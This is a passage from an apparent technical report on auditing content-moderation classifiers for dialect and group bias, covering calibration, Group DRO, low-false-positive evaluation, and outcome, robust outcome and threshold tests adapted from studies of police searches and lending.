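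Temperature scaling would not remove a double standard, though. It leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 and keeps all items in the same order, so every decision at that threshold stays the same. In the miscalibrated example, B's messages with a true risk of 0.3 would still get the same score as A's messages with a true risk of 0.6.

Good calibration on a balanced test set is also weak evidence of good calibration on real traffic, because balancing changes the risk that each score corresponds to. Neither study breaks its results down by dialect or by the group a text mentions, so they can't show whether a given score corresponds to the same risk for each dialect or group.

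### A comparison of training methods

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, measured calibration by the group mentioned in a comment. Surana trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 online comments in three ways and tested it on 20,000 more. Ordinary training minimizes the average error. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare combinations of group and label. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps shifting weight towards whichever combination the model currently gets most wrong.

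The table shows results for comments that mention white people. The calibration gap is their expected calibration error (ECE) minus the ECE of comments that mention no group.

| Training method | BPSN AUC | Calibration gap | Harmless comments scored above 0.9 | ECE when no group is mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 7.7 points | 0.5% | 1.0 points |
| Reweighted | 0.88 | 23.2 points | 10.4% | 2.5 points |
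| Group DRO | 0.87 | 1.7 points | 9.3% | 11.8 points |

Ordinary training gave an overall ECE of 1.3 points, but ECE was higher for each of the eight groups than for comments that mentioned no group. Reweighting improved BPSN AUC for every group but widened every group's calibration gap. The gap probably widened because the weights made toxic comments about each group count as much as harmless ones, so the model learned from a far higher share of toxic comments than occurs in the real population. Group DRO closed the gap mainly by making the scores poorly calibrated for all comments.

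Part of each gap is probably the small-sample error described above, because the groups had between 83 and 566 test comments, compared with more than 18,000 in the background. That error can't explain all of the 23-point gap. ECE also ignores the sign of an error, so the gaps alone don't show whether the model's scores were too high or too low.

Surana interprets low BPSN AUC combined with high BNSP AUC as characteristic of a model that treats identity terms as signs of toxicity. But Group B shows the same pattern with calibrated scores, so individual cases are more persuasive evidence. For example, a harmless remark comparing how often police shoot white and Black people scored 0.68 for toxicity after ordinary training and 0.99 after reweighting.

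### Failure at very low false positive rates

An AUC can improve while the results at a strict threshold get much worse. Reweighting raised BPSN AUC by a tenth, but a platform that removed only comments scoring above 0.9 would have removed about 20 times as many harmless comments about white people as before reweighting. The exact multiple is unreliable because the starting rate of 0.5% represents a single comment.

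AUC equals the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Most platforms can't tolerate wrongly blocking more than about 1% of harmless text, so the false positive rates they can accept make up only about a hundredth of that average. A classifier that caught no harmful text at false positive rates below 1% could still have an AUC of 0.99.

*Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study by Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), found a large effect of this kind. It tested whether classifiers do better when they write out their reasoning before deciding. Reasoning generally raised accuracy and AUC. But a safety classifier based on Llama-3-8B, with its threshold set to flag at most 1% of harmless text, caught 40.0% of harmful text without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

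Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, including scores that were wrong. In one case, the estimated chance that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. A strict threshold can't exclude such errors without also excluding correctly flagged text with the same or lower scores. In tests on a related task, detecting made-up answers, averaging the scores from both modes did about as well as the better mode, or better. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends measuring detection at a stated low false positive rate and testing the threshold on realistic traffic.

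An auditor comparing groups must also decide whether to fix the false positive rate for everyone together or for each group separately. Suppose the auditor sets it at 1% for each group in the example. With the calibrated scores, the platform would have to flag every message scoring 0.9, plus 68% of A's messages scoring 0.6 but only 8% of B's. The true positive rates would be 24% for A and 27% for B. These rates measure how well the classifier ranks each group's messages, not how it would perform on a platform with one threshold. A platform that adopted the separate thresholds would hold A to a harsher standard than B.

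Estimating low rates also requires large samples. With 200 harmless texts per group, a false positive rate of 1% means two texts were wrongly flagged, and one more error would raise the rate to 1.5%.

### What each repair costs

In the miscalibrated example, a platform could recalibrate group B's scores, raise the threshold for everyone, or reduce B's false positive rate until it matches A's. The table shows the number of messages affected.

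| Repair | B: harmless flagged | B: harmful missed | A: harmless flagged | A: harmful missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 35 | 13 | 63 | 261 |
| Recalibrate B's scores | 45 | 80 | 13 | 63 | 201 |
| Raise the threshold to 0.7 for everyone | 45 | 80 | 1 | 81 | 207 |
| Match B's false positive rate to A's | 12 | 130 | 13 | 63 | 218 |

Recalibration makes the scores for B's messages equal their true risk, so a given threshold corresponds to the same risk in both groups. The classifier then flags 105 fewer harmless messages from B, but it also lets through 45 more harmful ones, which leaves the people they target worse off. The platform could get the same result by keeping the original scores and using a threshold of 0.7 for B and 0.5 for A. Separate thresholds can therefore remove a double standard when the scores are miscalibrated, although they would create one if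 the scores were accurate.

The platform can raise the threshold for everyone without knowing who belongs to which group, but the double standard remains because it still flags B's messages at a true risk of 0.6 and now flags A's only at 0.9. The targets of 18 more harmful messages from A also lose protection, even though the error being repaired didn't involve A. Matching the false positive rates goes further than correcting the scores and leaves B with the more lenient standard, as matching them did when the scores were calibrated.

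These figures weight every error equally. A platform that weights false positives and false negatives differently would still need calibrated scores to apply its threshold consistently.

Recalibration can work at scale. Tax and colleagues developed a method that trains decision trees to correct a model's scores, using those scores and features such as a user's country. It repeats this until the corrections stop improving predictions on held-out data. In 24 of 27 live tests at Meta, it beat a standard method that fits one correction curve for everybody. Those results concern overall prediction quality and don't show how much the method reduces disparities between dialects.

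Separate thresholds helped little in Surana's study. The difference in error rates between comments mentioning white people and those mentioning no group fell from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, while the difference for comments mentioning Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. Moving a threshold can correct scores that are uniformly too high or too low, but many of the errors here were harmless comments that scored as high as toxic ones. Subgroup AUC was 0.76 for comments mentioning white people, compared with 0.94 for all comments.

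Human review had a similar limit. When people reviewed the 30% of comments the model was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell from 5.4% to 0.8%. The difference almost vanished for comments mentioning women, but it was still 11.4 points for those mentioning white people. The model had been confident in many of its mistakes, so reviewers never saw them. With Group DRO, reviewing the least confident cases raised the error rate on the rest.

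### Objections to treating groups differently

Recalibrating by group means that the same score leads to different decisions depending on the group. Many people object to that on principle, and US constitutional law reflects the objection. Courts apply heightened scrutiny when a government bases decisions explicitly on race. That rule doesn't bind private platforms, but they may still not want a filter with a separate setting for Black writers.

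Corbett-Davies and colleagues answer that ignoring group membership can be unfair. Women are less likely to commit another violent crime than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores gender overstates women's risk and can lead to harsher decisions about them. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason. By the same argument, a filter that overstates the risk of messages in one dialect already treats speakers of that dialect differently, and recalibrating the filter would correct this.

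The argument is easier to apply to some groups than to others. Dialect, language and the group a message mentions are visible in the text, so a platform can correct for them without recording anyone's identity. The text usually doesn't show whether the writer of a slur belongs to the group it targets. To find out, a platform would have to ask users about their race or sexuality, or guess, and some guesses would be wrong.

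Any correction also depends on who uses the dialect. If trolls learned that the platform had lowered the scores for group B's dialect, they could imitate it to get abuse past the filter. Messages in the dialect would then be riskier than the corrected scores indicate. The platform would have to raise the scores again, which would block more messages from harmless writers in group B.

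## Outcome tests: comparing how often flags are right

Checking calibration near the threshold requires the classifier's scores, which outsiders rarely have. Economists had the same problem studying bankers and police officers, who don't write down a probability before they refuse a loan or search a car. In 1957 Gary Becker proposed a test of discrimination that doesn't need scores because it compares how the decisions turned out.

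### From loans to flags

In his *Nobel Lecture*, Becker (1993) used mortgages to explain the idea. Researchers had compared approval rates for Black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories. Becker thought they should have compared the profits on loans to each group. A bank that discriminates accepts white applicants who are only just worth lending to and rejects equally creditworthy Black applicants. The Black applicants it accepts are therefore stronger on average, so it should earn more on their loans.

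The outcome test works in the opposite direction for police searches than for loans, because a search is a burden and a loan is a benefit. If officers search Black drivers on weaker suspicion, those searches should have a lower hit rate, which is the share of searches that turn up drugs or weapons.

A classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is like the hit rate of searches. If 70% of flags on messages in one dialect are right but only 50% in another, the classifier may be flagging the second dialect on weaker evidence. An auditor can measure precision by reviewing only the flagged messages. Measuring the false positive rate takes more work because it also requires labels for messages that the classifier let through.

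According to Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, Becker's key insight about prejudice was that a biased decision maker acts as if willing to pay for the bias, for example by giving up profitable loans. A classifier has no prejudices, but if it overstates the risk of messages in one dialect, it similarly wastes flags on harmless ones.

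### What comparing flag rates leaves out

The simpler alternative is the flag-rate test, which economists call the benchmark test. In the two-group example with calibrated scores, the platform flags 4% of group A's messages and 15% of group B's because a larger share of B's messages score above the shared threshold. An auditor using the flag-rate test would wrongly conclude that B faces a lower threshold.

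Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, describe this as omitted-variable bias, because the comparison leaves out a difference between the groups that legitimately affects the decision. Auditors usually respond by comparing similar items, such as messages on the same topic in the same forum. But two messages about an election can match on everything the auditor recorded even though only one contains a veiled threat.

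Adjusting for too much can hide a real double standard. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) give the example of police who search pedestrians more readily in neighborhoods where many minority residents live. An analyst who compares people only within each neighborhood would find no discrimination. Adjusting for the classifier's score would hide a double standard in moderation in the same way. In the variant of the moderation example where the classifier overstates the risk of B's messages, two messages with the same score always get the same decision, so the adjustment would remove the gap in flag rates even though the scores cause the double standard.

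Becker's test does not require finding and measuring every relevant difference between groups. If group B sends twice as many messages of every kind, the platform flags twice as many, but the share of flags that are right stays the same.

### Why precision can also mislead

Simoiu and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how the outcome test fails. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the low-risk drivers from the high-risk ones, and they search anyone with at least a 10% chance, whatever their race.

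Searches of white drivers then succeed 75% of the time and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. Officers apply the same 10% threshold to everyone, but Becker's reasoning would imply that they search Black drivers on weaker suspicion. Any shared threshold above 1% and up to 50% would produce the same hit rates, so we can infer very little about the threshold from them.

Infra-marginality is the cause here too, because precision averages over all flagged items, including those far above the threshold. In the two-group example, precision is 67.5% for group A and 70% for group B. B's is higher because messages with a risk of 0.9 make up a third of its flags but only a quarter of A's.

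An auditor using the outcome test would wrongly conclude that the platform treats A worse, and one using the flag-rate test would wrongly conclude that it treats B worse. With only 190 flags, chance alone could easily explain a gap of 2.5 points, but a much larger sample with the same proportions would make the wrong conclusion statistically significant.

The two tests also often conflict in real data. Simoiu and colleagues examined 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014.

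| Drivers | Share searched | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% |

Both tests suggest that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. For Asian drivers the tests conflict, because officers searched them less often than white drivers but also found contraband less often when they did. Both tests pointed to bias against Black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one, and they conflicted in the other 42.

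Economists have defended the outcome test in several ways. In 2001, Knowles, Persico and Todd modeled drivers who carry contraband less often when they are more likely to be searched. In equilibrium, the model's hit rate equals the search threshold, so comparing groups' average hit rates correctly compares their thresholds. Critics objected that drivers would have to know their chance of being searched. Few people who post online know their chance of being flagged either, though spammers may learn it by testing the filter.

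In 2006 Anwar and Fang compared officers of different races. If no officers are prejudiced, driver groups should rank in the same order by search rate, and in the same order by hit rate, whatever the officer's race. This test can't detect a bias that all officers share. It might work for a team of human moderators, but a platform with one classifier has no second decision maker to compare it with.

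### Requiring both tests to agree

Under Gaebler and Goel's robust outcome test, an auditor concludes that group B faces a lower flagging threshold only if the platform flags B's messages more often than the other group's and those flags are right less often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

They proved that this conclusion is correct under one main condition, the monotone likelihood ratio property. It requires group B's share of the messages to either keep rising or keep falling as the messages' risk increases. Camp used the same condition, and groups A and B meet it.

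The proof shows that if B's threshold is the same as A's or higher, at least one of the two tests will not indicate a lower threshold for B.

- If B has the higher base rate, the condition ensures that B's flags would be right at least as often as A's with equal thresholds. Raising B's threshold can only make them more accurate, so the outcome test can't suggest a lower bar for B.
- If B has the lower base rate, the condition ensures that the platform would flag B's messages no more often than A's with equal thresholds. Raising B's threshold can only reduce the number of flags, so the flag-rate test can't suggest a lower bar for B.

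Therefore, if both tests point to a lower threshold for group B, then B does face one. The auditor can conclude this without knowing which group has the higher base rate.

The table applies the test to the example, with different thresholds for the true risk at which the platform starts flagging.

| Flags A from | Flags B from | Flag rate, A and B | Precision, A and B | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
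| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4% and 15% | 67.5% and 70% | Inconclusive |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 4% and 30% | 67.5% and 50% | Lower bar for B |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 10% and 15% | 45% and 70% | Inconclusive |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10% and 5% | 45% and 90% | Lower bar for A |

The first row is the original example, where the platform has no double standard and the test correctly finds none. The second row is the miscalibrated variant, where the test correctly finds a lower bar for B. In the third row, the platform holds A to a lower bar, but the test misses it because B sends so many more risky messages that the platform still flags B more often. In the fourth row, the double standard against A is large enough that the platform flags A more often than B, and the test detects it.

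If each group's threshold can be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, there are nine combinations. The robust test never points to the wrong group. It detects all three double standards against B, but only one of the three against A. The flag-rate test alone would point to B in eight of the nine combinations and be wrong in five of those eight.

### Evidence from lending, courts, schools and police

The proof is only useful if real groups come close to meeting the condition. Gaebler and Goel checked this with four data sets, covering online loan applicants, defendants scored by COMPAS, pedestrians stopped by New York police, and law school students. They estimated each person's risk or chance of success and used the estimates to divide people into ten levels. In every comparison of Black or Hispanic people with white people, one group's share rose or fell fairly steadily across the levels, though never perfectly.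 The estimates are approximate, partly because some outcomes are missing, such as whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid.

They then used these risk distributions to simulate decisions with a wide range of thresholds for each group. When the thresholds were equal, the robust test was almost always inconclusive, as it should be. When it did find discrimination, it nearly always identified the right group. The ordinary outcome test often found discrimination where there was none, or found it against the group the simulated decision makers favored.

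The robust test gains this reliability but is inconclusive more often, especially when base rates differ a lot. The group with the higher base rate then tends to be flagged both more often and more accurately, even if its threshold is moderately lower. This could seriously limit the test's use in moderation. In the tweets Tonneau and colleagues studied, hate was about eight times as common in India as in Kenya, so the test might detect only a very large difference in thresholds between those countries.

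Another simulation replaced strict thresholds with a rule under which higher risk made a positive decision more likely but not certain. The robust test still performed well. But when base rates differed substantially and decisions depended only loosely on risk, the ordinary outcome test almost always suggested a lower standard for the group with the lower base rate, whatever the actual standards were. An auditor of a weak classifier should therefore be especially wary of comparing precision alone.

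Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million police stops that 56 California agencies made in 2022. It indicated that 33 agencies searched Black people, and 32 searched Hispanic people, on weaker evidence than white people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. In about a third of agencies, the ordinary outcome test suggested that officers searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with a large body of earlier research.

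The California results are persuasive, but they don't prove that the test works, because nobody knows the officers' true thresholds. Gaebler and Goel couldn't check the condition directly, because officers recorded many details only when they searched someone. They relied instead on the New York data, where the condition roughly held.

### When a classifier reads one dialect less well

The condition is most plausible when people in both groups are about equally difficult to judge. That assumption is questionable for safety classifiers, which often learn from far more text in one dialect than in another. Gaebler and Goel warn that the test may produce wrong results when one group is substantially easier to judge.

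Simoiu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which both tests mislead. Police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. The higher search rate and lower success rate for red drivers both suggest that police apply a lower bar to them. But officers actually discriminate against blue drivers, searching them when the chance of finding contraband is at least 25%, compared with 30% for red drivers. The tests mislead because officers can more easily tell which blue drivers have contraband, so they rule out more of the innocent ones and find more of the guilty ones. In moderation, the red drivers would correspond to posts in a dialect that the classifier handles poorly.

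The test can also indicate a double standard when both groups face the same threshold. Gaebler and Goel illustrate this with a bank that lends to anyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. It approves 38% of one group and 50% of the other, and borrowers in the first group repay more often (67% versus 62%). The bank appears stricter with the first group by both approval rate and repayment rate, although the only relevant difference between the groups is how their risks are distributed.

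The same problem arises with the classifier that gives all 300 of B's heated messages a calibrated score of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the platform flags 30% of B's messages with a precision of 50%, as in the miscalibrated variant. The robust test therefore again indicates a lower threshold for B.

That result is right if risk means the probability of harm that a competent reader would see in the text, because the platform flags B's messages at a true risk of 0.3. It is a false alarm if risk means the probability of harm given the limited information the classifier can extract from the text. The distinction may not matter to writers whose harmless messages are removed, but engineers need it to choose a fix. Recalibration would correct miscalibrated scores, whereas calibrated scores would improve only if the classifier learned to interpret the dialect.

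A small change in the threshold can also change the result completely. At 0.55, the platform would flag none of B's messages, so B would have no precision to compare. When harm is rare and the threshold is well above the base rate, a classifier that reads a dialect badly will often flag that dialect less and be right less often when it does. The robust test is then inconclusive, so it could easily miss a problem like the one Sabadin and colleagues found with Qwen3Guard, which left most implicit hate in Hindi unflagged.

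A platform whose scores are calibrated and informative in both dialects can use them to check the condition, but it can also use them to compare the risk of borderline messages directly. Gaebler and Goel expect their test to be most useful when such data are missing, which makes it better suited to outside auditors. Before relying on the test, an auditor should check how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless text in each dialect. If the classifier does much worse in one dialect, agreement between the two tests is good evidence of a problem but weak evidence about its cause.

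Outcome tests can also mislead when thresholds vary because decision makers weigh factors that the analyst can't see. Canay and colleagues show that this can happen even if the analyst knows exactly how borderline cases turned out and the hidden factors have nothing to do with group membership. For instance, a bail judge may consider whether a defendant would lose their job if jailed.

Using one classifier with one threshold avoids this complication, but a platform may set a lower threshold in live chat or for accounts that have broken its rules before. An auditor could test each setting separately, but this would hide a double standard if the platform had chosen the lower threshold for live chat because speakers of one dialect often use it. Comparing people within neighborhoods can hide biased policing in the same way.

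### Deciding which flags were right

Police usually know whether a search found a weapon, but deciding whether a message is harmful requires judgment. The outcome test therefore needs someone to make that judgment independently of the classifier.

The most defensible approach is blind expert review. The auditor draws a random sample of flagged messages from each dialect and mixes in some unflagged ones, so that reviewers can't assume every message was flagged. Reviewers should understand the dialect and see the conversation around each message, but not the message's score or what the platform did with it. Reviewers who share the classifier's misunderstandings will judge wrong flags to be correct, and that problem needs separate treatment.

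The choice of reviewers also affects which flags are judged to be right. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) compared how different groups judged the same comments. The predicted probability of wanting a comment removed was 0.33 for women and 0.30 for men. It was 0.39 for Asian participants, 0.35 for Black participants and 0.33 for Hispanic participants, all higher than for white participants.

Gaps of that size could distort an outcome test. Suppose the auditor recruits a separate panel for each dialect, and B's panel is stricter. B's flags will then appear more accurate than they are, which could hide a double standard against B. The auditor could instead have people who know both dialects review all the messages, or have both panels review a shared set to compare their strictness.

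Comparing precision between groups also requires a reasonably large sample of reviewed flags from each. In the miscalibrated variant, the difference in flag rates is far too large to be chance, but the difference in precision is less certain because group A has only 40 flags. Gaebler and Goel suggest calculating a p-value for each comparison and using the larger one, which here is about 0.014. An auditor would need to review around 700 flags per group to distinguish a precision of 65% from one of 70%, and more to be reasonably sure of detecting the gap.

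Meta already uses samples to estimate what share of the content it acted on really broke its rules (*Precision*, 2025). Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* puts that share for the third quarter of 2025 above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. These figures are global, so to run the robust test, an auditor would need the same estimate for each dialect, along with the number of posts and removals in that dialect.

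Reviews also have to be independent of the system they check. Meta has begun using AI to help measure how common violating content is, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If a platform also used AI to judge whether its removals were correct, and that model misread the same dialect as the classifier, the platform would count many wrongful removals as correct.

Appeals are an easier source of outcomes, because platforms already record which decisions they reverse. Alesina and La Ferrara used a similar approach to test for racial bias in US death sentences, comparing how often courts overturned them. But courts review nearly all death sentences, while many people whose posts are removed probably never appeal.

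The result can depend on who appeals. In the miscalibrated variant, the platform wrongly flags 13 of A's messages and 150 of B's. Suppose 6 of A's wrongly flagged writers appeal but only 30 of B's do, perhaps because B's writers expect to lose, and that these appeals all succeed and no others do. Then 85% of A's flags and 90% of B's would stand. B's flags would look more accurate than A's, although their true precision is 50%, compared with 67.5% for A's. The robust test would be inconclusive and fail to detect the double standard.

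Some evidence suggests that who requests a review affects what gets reviewed. On X, users can ask volunteers to add a fact-check, known as a Community Note, to a post. *Request a Note* (2025) analyzed 98,685 posts that received such requests and found that users more often requested notes on posts by Democrats, while volunteers more often wrote them on posts by Republicans. Fact-check requests differ from appeals, but anyone who relied on either would be studying a selected set of posts.

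If appeals are the only data available, the auditor should report what share of flagged writers in each group appealed. Reviewing a random sample of the flags that nobody appealed is better.

### Applications so far

No published study appears to have applied the outcome test or its robust version to a safety classifier's flags. Audits such as the one by Hartmann and colleagues instead compare error rates and AUC between groups. The robust test is therefore still an untested proposal for moderation.

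The closest example also comes from Community Notes, where people rather than a classifier do the flagging. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand studied notes that labeled English-language posts as misleading between January 2023 and June 2024. Wolfson College, Oxford, reports that a politically diverse group of users rated 10% of the notes on Republican posts as helpful, compared with 7% of those on Democratic posts. Republican posts received about 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democratic posts, according to Fabio Giglietto's *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*.

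Together these figures imply that volunteers proposed about 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones. If a helpful rating counts as a correct flag, Republican posts were flagged more often and the flags were right more often, so the robust test would be inconclusive. The outcome test alone would suggest a lower bar for flagging Democratic posts. Neither result is secure, because calculating a proper flag rate would also require the total number of posts from each party.

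The robust test has had a fuller trial in scientific peer review, where *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) applied it to 10,416 borderline submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, the conference accepted those without an author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often. If these papers had faced a higher bar, the accepted ones should have done better afterwards than other accepted papers. The study made 27 comparisons by institution, country and gender, using measures such as later citations, and none gave reliable evidence of a higher bar.

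They also checked what happened to rejected papers, and a platform could similarly review messages it didn't flag. In the miscalibrated variant, 5.0% of B's unflagged messages are harmful, compared with 6.6% of A's, which correctly suggests that B faces a lower bar. With calibrated scores, however, B's figure is 9.4%, which wrongly suggests that A faces the lower bar. Reviewing unflagged messages therefore doesn't avoid the problem of infra-marginality, and when harm is rare, an auditor would have to read a large number of them.

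Ibrahim and colleagues don't treat their result as an exoneration. Almost all of the acceptance gap came from papers posted online before the decision, which made their authors easy to identify. The people making the final decisions may have used an author's institution as a guide to quality, even though reviews were supposed to be anonymous. If that guide was accurate, outcome tests might not detect its use.

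A classifier could use dialect in the same way. If messages in one dialect were harmful more often than messages in another, a classifier could raise the score of every ambiguous message in the first dialect by an amount that was correct on average. Its flags might then be right equally often in both dialects, but some harmless messages would be flagged only because of their dialect.

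## Estimating the threshold each group faces

A double standard means that two groups face different thresholds, but flag rates and precision also depend on messages far from either threshold. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the thresholds, or compare only the cases closest to them. Most of their methods come from studies of police officers and judges.

### How the threshold test works

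Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test to study police searches of drivers. It needs only the number of stops, searches and successful searches for each racial group in each police department. The test models every stop in three steps:

1. The driver has some probability p of carrying contraband, given everything the officer can see. The model draws p from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Each group in each department has its own curve, which depends on the group's average risk and on how much risk varies from driver to driver.
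2. The officer searches the driver if p is at least as high as the department's threshold for the driver's group.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

A group's search rate is then the share of its curve above the threshold, and its hit rate is the average risk within that share. The researchers look for the curves and thresholds that best fit the recorded rates.

Unlike the flag-rate test, this method doesn't require a record of every clue the officer noticed, such as a driver's nervousness, because p already reflects them all. In moderation, messages would replace stops, flags would replace searches, and forums would replace departments. A reviewer would decide which flagged messages were harmful.

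### Why one department isn't enough

A group's search rate and hit rate don't determine the threshold it faces. In the earlier example of red and blue drivers from Simoiu and colleagues, the search rates (71% and 64%) and hit rates (39% and 44%) fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, a double standard against blue drivers. The same rates fit thresholds of 30% and 35% equally well, which would be a double standard against red drivers.

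The two explanations differ in how risk varies among blue drivers. If their threshold is 35%, their average risk is 39% and most drivers are fairly close to that average. If their threshold is 25%, their average risk is 34% and the spread is about twice as large. More stops by the same department wouldn't settle the question, because each group has three unknowns (average risk, spread and threshold) and only two observed rates.

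Simoiu and colleagues get around this by combining departments. With 100 departments and four racial groups, there are 1,200 unknowns but only 800 observed rates. They assume that each curve combines a group effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every group. If one group's odds of carrying contraband are 1.5 times another's in one department, they must then be 1.5 times as high in every department. This leaves 606 unknowns. The model also pulls the estimates for departments with few stops towards the state average. Very small samples are still a problem, and *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applied the test only to locations with at least 1,000 stops.

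Combining departments in this way doesn't provide enough data to compare only two groups, because there are always two more unknowns than observed rates. An auditor comparing two dialects across many forums would have the same problem. But if one classifier applied the same effective threshold to each dialect in every forum, three forums would give 12 rates for 10 unknowns. That assumption would fail if the classifier overstated a dialect's risk more in some forums than in others.

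### What the test found in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to the 4.5 million North Carolina stops.

| Drivers | Estimated search threshold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 15% | 14% to 16% |
| Black | 7% | 3% to 10% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 5% to 8% |
| Asian | 13% | 11% to 16% |

The flag-rate and outcome tests disagreed about Asian drivers, but the threshold test estimates that Asian drivers face a threshold close to that of white drivers. The first two tests also conflicted for Black drivers in 42 of the 100 departments, and the threshold test found a lower threshold for Black than for white drivers in nearly all of them.

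Raleigh was one of the departments where the simpler tests conflicted. Officers there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test would suggest that white drivers faced the lower threshold, but the threshold test estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. In the model, a larger share of the Black drivers were high-risk, which raised their hit rate. Some other evidence supports this. Stopped Black drivers were three times as likely as stopped white drivers to be searched because an officer had seen suspected contraband, and 52% of such searches succeeded. Simoiu and colleagues still say it is hard to be sure which test is right about Raleigh.

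The fitted model matched the recorded search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and the hit rates to within about 3 percentage points. This close fit is weak evidence that the estimated thresholds are correct, since both explanations of the red and blue drivers fit their rates perfectly. A placebo test that replaced race with the day of the week or the season is more informative. The estimated thresholds barely differed across days or seasons, as one would expect.

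They also repeated the analysis using only searches for which officers had recorded probable cause, leaving out those that probably involved people on probation. All the thresholds rose, but they remained lower for Black drivers (8%) and Hispanic drivers (21%) than for Asian drivers (38%) and white drivers (40%). Officers may have used lower thresholds when they suspected a more serious offense, but the analysis couldn't check this because the data didn't include the suspected offense. A similar problem would arise if a platform flagged possible threats at a lower probability than possible insults and one dialect's messages included more possible threats.

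### A faster version and its assumptions

Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replaced the beta distribution with one that is easier to compute. Fitting the model to 2.7 million police stops of pedestrians in New York then took under a minute instead of nearly two hours. The new thresholds had a correlation of 0.95 with the old ones. The faster version assumes that the signals from guilty and innocent people follow two bell curves of equal width. A group's risk distribution then depends only on its base rate and the distance between the two curves, and that distance determines the AUC.

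The two-group example shows how much the threshold depends on the base rate and the AUC. The platform flags 15% of group B's messages, and 70% of those flags are correct. Under the faster model, if 13% of B's messages were harmful and the AUC were 0.96, the threshold would be 28%. If 30% were harmful and the AUC were 0.79, it would be 56%.

A moderation auditor can narrow this range by reviewing a random sample of unflagged messages to estimate the base rate. With B's true base rate of 18.5%, the model gives a threshold of 44%. This is consistent with the platform's threshold of 0.5, because any threshold above 0.3 and up to 0.6 produces the same flags. Police researchers can rarely do this, because nobody knows what the drivers who weren't searched were carrying.

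Pierson and colleagues also adapted the test to data that cover only people who were stopped, using census figures to estimate whom officers could have stopped. The estimated thresholds were about 6% for white pedestrians, 1% for Black pedestrians and 2% for Hispanic pedestrians. These estimates changed little when the researchers halved or doubled the assumed share of white people. An auditor who sees only removed posts might similarly use an outside estimate of each dialect's share of all posts.

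Goel helped develop both versions of the threshold test, but he and Gaebler criticize it because its results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and the data alone don't determine them. The two versions agreed closely in New York, but other curves or other data could still give different results.

Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found another sign of instability in the New York data. They fitted the faster version separately to stops in daylight and after dark, using only times of day that are light in some seasons and dark in others. The two sets of estimates differed sharply, although a group's risk distribution shouldn't change much with the light. Their own version uses one risk distribution for both conditions and doesn't allow a threshold to be higher after dark. In simulations, it detected more of the true double standards but estimated the thresholds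 less accurately. The simulated data followed the new version's assumptions, which favored it. Yuan and Ye suggest using it to audit AI models by varying the amount of context in the prompt instead of the light, but they haven't tried this.

### Comparing only borderline cases

Marginal outcome tests compare only the cases that the decision maker came closest to deciding the other way, which avoids modeling the whole risk distribution. In the two-group example with calibrated scores, the least risky flagged messages have a 60% chance of being harmful in both groups, so the test correctly finds no double standard. In the miscalibrated variant, the chance is 60% in group A and 30% in group B.

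Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, assumes little more than that the decision maker ranks cases and acts on those beyond some threshold. If two groups' borderline cases then turn out differently on average, the decision maker can't have both ranked cases by an accurate prediction of the outcome and used the same threshold for everyone. Comparing borderline cases can't distinguish prejudice from a mistaken belief, because a judge who dislikes a group and one who sincerely overestimates its risk can make identical decisions.

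Equal outcomes for borderline cases don't prove equal treatment. Hull cites Feigenberg and Miller's study of Texas traffic stops, where the marginal outcome test found no bias even though state troopers searched minority drivers more often. The typical trooper appeared to choose which drivers to search more or less at random, but searched minority drivers at a higher rate. A classifier that flagged messages at random, but at a higher rate in one dialect, would also pass the test if harm were equally common in both dialects.

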